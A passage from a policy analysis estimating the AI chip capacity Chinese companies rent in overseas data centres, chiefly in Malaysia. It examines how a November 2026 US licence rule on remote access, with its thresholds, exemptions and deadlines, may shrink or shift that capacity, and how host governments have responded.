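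Malaysian critics make a similar point. Aliran's *Is Malaysia an AI nation or just another AI landlord?* (2026), by Kua Kia Soong, argues that countries advance by building their own expertise and products, and contrasts this with the RM385.7 billion of approved investment related to data centres. The Star's *AI economy* (2026) questions the official theory that computing power will create high-value jobs. Malaysia also bears the local burden of hosting the data centres. 9DASHLINE's *Malaysia's gamble* reports that water shortages in Johor and Selangor have led state authorities to slow approvals, and warns that Malaysia may be subsidising foreign companies' computing.

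A Malaysian start-up can't use chips in Malaysia that ByteDance has reserved unless the contract lets the owner resell idle time. Aolani says its expansion will serve global cloud and AI companies and support local demand, but it hasn't published how many chips it will set aside for local customers. There is some evidence of local shortages. Woon Tai Hai of the National Tech Association of Malaysia said US export curbs were delaying local developers' projects and raising their costs, according to The Sun's *Defining moment for Malaysia's AI data centre ambitions*. But he blamed the curbs, not foreign tenants, so his remarks don't show that Chinese companies are crowding Malaysians out.

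The two governments may also mean different things by "domestic use". Johari said that chips subject to US restrictions should enter Malaysia for domestic use, not re-export. A chip that stays in Johor and runs ByteDance's computing seems to meet that standard, but US regulators would treat the same work as Chinese. Malaysia has since said that its data centres must comply with the US rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), so the American definition may prevail in practice.

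### A separate line for rented chips

A national estimate can serve all these purposes if it keeps rented chips on their own line, with a date and a status. For China it might look like this:

| Line | H100e | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies (Epoch AI's count) | about 1,050,000 | December 2025 | Delivered |
| From Chinese makers that Epoch doesn't track | about 200,000 | April 2026 | Sold |
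| Smuggled into China | 660,000 | December 2025 | Delivered, uncertain |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | April 2026 | Contracted and installed, mixed |

The first three lines add up to about 1.9 million H100e, roughly what Chinese companies would keep if every foreign provider cut them off. Adding the fourth line gives 2.5 to 3.7 million H100e that they might be able to use, minus any chips the providers hadn't yet installed.

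Leased buildings should be counted on a separate line, in megawatts. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese hyperscalers' overseas leases to double between 2026 and 2029 and approach 4,000 megawatts, which implies about 2,000 now. That figure excludes the "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" that the same companies rent from Western clouds. Converting 2,000 megawatts at the Batam rate would give 2.3 million H100e, but many of the buildings hold ordinary servers, and the tenant may own the AI chips in others.

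Behind the national figure, each cluster needs a record of its own. Here is one for Aolani's:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Aolani, Singapore |
| Location | Malaysia |
| Tenant's ultimate parent | ByteDance, China |
| Planned | 36,000 B200s, or 90,000 H100e (March 2026) |
| Installed | No count; about 3,000 H100e across all of Aolani's sites (March 2026) |
| Used | No count |
| End of contract | Not public |
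| Who could stop it | Aolani, its landlord, Malaysia, the United States |

The dates matter because Aolani's plans change quickly. In September 2026 it said that 22,000 new chips in Malaysia and the Philippines would bring its total to more than 48,000 in early 2027. That leaves about 26,000 for everything else, 10,000 fewer than the ByteDance plan alone, so either that plan has shrunk or it includes some of the new chips. In October Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, on top of about 80 megawatts committed in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). The 80 megawatts would power a cluster about the size of the one planned for ByteDance. The 500 megawatts could power 585,000 H100e, but they should not be counted as capacity because a letter of intent is weaker than a contract.

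Malaysia may soon collect part of this record. Under the law that Johari is considering, companies that want to build data centres would disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips. AsiaOne's report doesn't mention tenants. If companies don't have to name them, the ministry could count chips by location, and perhaps by owner, but it couldn't tell how many of them Chinese companies were using. Developers often don't know their tenants when they apply, so the ministry would need to ask for the tenant's ultimate parent once the chips are running, and again whenever the lease passes to another company.

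## Whether the capacity will survive the US licence rule of November 2026

All the estimates of rented chips describe the market before 19 November 2026, when a US regulation first required a licence for large-scale renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will review applications case by case, without committing to approve or refuse them. How much capacity Chinese companies keep will depend mostly on BIS's decisions on a few very large leases.

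### What needs a licence

Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Foreign subsidiaries with a Chinese parent count as Chinese companies, and the rule treats companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo the same way.

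"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. The limit applies to the total a data centre provides to such companies, so dividing a site among several Chinese tenants does not avoid it. BIS also adds together sites that an operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system.

The licence requirement applies to data centres in Norway as well as in Johor. It also applies to a provider that bought chips for other customers and later leases them to a Chinese company, even if the provider had no part in the original export. The rule still covers chips that are built into a foreign-made server.

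The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It also equals about 330 B200s, which would fill fewer than five of the racks in Aolani's planned cluster. Every cluster with a public chip count is well above the threshold.

| Cluster | Chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's in Johor, for ByteDance (forecast) | 250,000 B300-equivalents | 750 |
| Aolani's in Malaysia, for ByteDance (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 108 |
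| Datasection's in Osaka, for Tencent | 5,000 B200s | 15 |
| Nscale's in Norway, for ByteDance | 2,304 B200s | 7 |
| INF Tech's in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 7 |
| Aolani's existing servers (estimate) | 3,000 H100s | 4 |

Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. A site just below it could still serve users or test small models. At 20% utilisation, 330 B200s would take about four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3, but more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

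The threshold could also affect hourly rental. A hyperscaler would reach it if 95 Chinese customers each rented one eight-chip server in the same data centre. If its data centres count as linked, it would reach the threshold even if those customers were spread over several countries. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

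### The two exemptions

Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, don't need a licence. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance probably gains most from this exemption, because TikTok runs on such a system. But the rough estimate of 55,000 H100e for TikTok is about 5% of Zakaria's median for all rented chips, so the exemption may protect a fairly small part of the total.

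It may also be hard to check. The same chips can run video recommendations during the day and train a language model at night, and cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run. If ByteDance said that half of the 625,000 H100e forecast for Johor was for recommendations, that would be almost six times the estimate for TikTok. The claim could still be true, since newer recommendation models may be much larger, but BIS would have good reason to ask for evidence.

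The second exemption is in a separate part of the rule, under which exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly.

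This second exemption doesn't cover renting to Chinese companies. Oracle can receive chips in Johor without a country licence, but it still needs a licence to lease ByteDance more than the threshold amount there. Both requirements apply to Aolani. Oracle accounts for 88% of the planned capacity in the named Southeast Asian deals, so the rule on Chinese tenants affects the total far more than the rule on the five countries does.

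### Ninety days for existing tenants

A data centre already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect must arrive by 21 December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times, reports that providers have 90 days to apply for a licence, but the rule requires them to obtain one within that time. A provider that applies in January and is still waiting on 18 February may have to stop service or take a legal risk. One executive told the newspaper that there was no guidance on how to apply.

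BIS also has to administer a rule written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication that they had never seen other officials write a BIS rule. This could slow the first decisions, because BIS staff may have to ask Treasury and council officials what the rule means.

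BIS warns that a provider that misses the licence deadline will "face future export restrictions", an unusual penalty that sounds more like losing access to new chips than being fined for using old ones. A neocloud that plans to expand can't risk that. A small company with a full data centre and no plans to buy more chips might, although BIS could also try to punish it under the rule's provisions on changes of use.

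Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about the legal status of deployments that predate the rule could be challenged. Challengers would probably cite BIS's earlier advice that its regulations did not cover cloud computing. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows this position considerably but does not completely overturn it. Challengers could also ask why Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it.

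The dispute could also affect future capacity. If BIS treats some earlier rentals as violations, a provider that applies for a licence would be describing its own conduct to the government. Some providers might prefer to drop their Chinese tenants quietly rather than apply.

### Signs that the capacity is shrinking

Some Chinese companies have already given up rented chips or plans to rent them. Tencent has left some prepaid contracts and expects its next model to be delayed, and Moonshot dropped its $150 million deal in Indonesia. These actual decisions are better evidence than forecasts.

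Nvidia has also restricted supply. It told server makers including Dell and Supermicro to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report covered in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) and elsewhere. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) says that Nvidia and its partners are still working out how to meet the new requirements and that it is unclear whether the halt is temporary. The reports don't say whether it covers American buyers such as Oracle, which don't need a country licence.

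A halt to shipments stops growth but doesn't remove chips that are already running. Chinese companies could lose access to some of those too, because data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to the article by Nanos and colleagues. If they succeed, the chips will keep running for someone else, and the Chinese total will fall even though the number of chips in the region stays the same.

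AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. At $70,000 to $80,000 per chip, the price of Tencent's overseas leases, that would pay for 157,000 to 180,000 chips. If these were all Blackwells for Chinese tenants, they would equal 390,000 to 450,000 H100e, around 40% of the planned capacity in the named Southeast Asian deals. Chinese companies have probably lost less capacity than this, because the $12.58 billion includes delayed business and may include non-Chinese customers.

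Lenders became cautious even before the rule. Banking executives said on 13 November that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). By then the smuggling investigation had alarmed the industry, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that new restrictions were close, so the rule can't have caused all the stalled deals.

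Shares in Malaysian companies that depend on data-centre construction fell when the market learned the details of the rule. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that MN Holdings dropped as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November. The fall shows what investors expect to happen to new construction, but it is little evidence about the chips that Chinese companies are renting now.

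The gloomiest forecast also concerns future projects. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators sign for large amounts of electricity in advance to fix the price, and may reserve half of it for Chinese clients. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Judging by Stan's earlier figures, that is more than fifteen times what was running in all of Southeast Asia in August, so operators could cancel half of it without switching off any rented chips.

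### How the capacity could persist or move

Without any licences, little of the capacity would remain lawful. If ByteDance kept 55,000 H100e for recommendations and 100 separate providers each leased 760 H100e to Chinese companies, the total would be 131,000 H100e, about 13% of Zakaria's median. Even 500 such providers would lease out only 380,000 H100e in total, and a company couldn't combine their chips for a large training run.

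Licences could preserve much more. If BIS approved both of Oracle's reported arrangements in Southeast Asia, Chinese companies could keep or complete up to 875,000 H100e, most of what they have reportedly planned there. BIS says the rule brings remote access into line with its controls on physical shipments. The US already allows some sales of H200s to China, so refusing a Chinese company the use of the same chip in Malaysia would be odd. That argument is weaker for Blackwells, which make up most of the largest reported deals.

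Chinese companies might also rent chips in the United States. BIS describes the rule as covering overseas data centres, and the licence requirement depends on an export or a transfer abroad, so a chip that an American company buys and installs in Texas seems to fall outside it. Nanos and colleagues, writing after the rule took effect, note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. To replace Zakaria's million H100e there, Chinese companies would need about 16% of the 6.5 million that American data centres might have for rent. That much would be hard to find quickly, and Congress or BIS could ban this use too.

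Moving to Europe or Japan would help less. A provider there doesn't need a licence to import chips, but it needs one to lease them to Chinese companies above the threshold. Moonshot was looking for 8,000 or more chips from European providers in early November. Because of the 90-day clause, signing before the rule arrived would have given a company only a few extra months. The reported lease between Tencent and Nscale in Indonesia became public on 1 December, so the rule has not ended all large deals, but reports don't show when they signed or whether they expect a licence.

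SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to change how they use the chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, they may train models in China and run the finished ones abroad, which would reverse the pattern that data-centre workers described in August. This shift seems plausible because inference works on small sites, while training needs large ones. Some renting would then survive, but in smaller amounts and at many more sites.

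Weak enforcement could also preserve some capacity. Nanos and colleagues report that Chinese customs records attribute 75 times as much server trade to Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Some of the gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and many of the servers are ordinary ones. But they also find that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which they take as a sign of AI chips. If the United States has failed to stop shipments of physical servers on that scale, it may struggle to identify a tenant that conceals itself by renting through another company.

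Large leases are easier to police than small ones. Oracle is a public American company with a lot to lose, and it could hardly lease hundreds of thousands of chips to ByteDance in secret. Any evasion is therefore more likely to preserve access to a few thousand chips at obscure providers than to the Johor cluster.

BIS could still change the rule. It is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for the industry to raise. Congress, however, might tighten controls. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill.

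### How host governments have responded

Under the rule, the US could impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and lower their status in its export-control system. BIS could also blacklist companies there. These threats are serious for Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne.

In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with AI chips weren't controlled goods. Its minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, took a very different tone on 18 November 2026, when he said that data-centre operators should comply with the US rule. But he also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the position of data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's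 *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official explanation.

Malaysia acted faster when the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Its advice to stop serving them affects at least one large Chinese tenant, Alibaba. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. Alibaba could lose access to those chips before February, even if BIS would have licensed the lease.

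Singapore's response was more guarded. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that officials said they were studying the details. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has promised to enforce the American rule, and Malaysia may need its proposed data-centre law before it can check who the tenants are.

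### Whether the rule will produce an official count

In August 2026, three months before the rule, the US government was still working out how Chinese companies rent chips. Licence applications could now supply much of that information, because BIS requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including direct and indirect Chinese ownership. An application for the Norwegian cluster, for example, should link ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary to its parent, which Nscale's public prospectus did not do.

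Adding up the applications would still give too low a total, because they would leave out recommender systems, sites below the threshold, chips in the United States, and providers that dropped their Chinese tenants before February. Some chips could also appear twice if both an exporter and a data centre applied for the same cluster. Unless BIS asks for the number of chips running on a given date, the applications may describe contracted capacity, as most press reports do.

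The monthly reports on American buyers should show how many chips exporters are sending to Oracle's sites in Malaysia, but they may not identify the tenant. BIS would have to match them with Oracle's licence application to learn how many of those chips ByteDance or Tencent will use.

The public might never see the result, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires BIS to keep licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees can request them. BIS could publish a total for all Chinese tenants without naming any company, but it does not commit to doing so in its summary of the rule.
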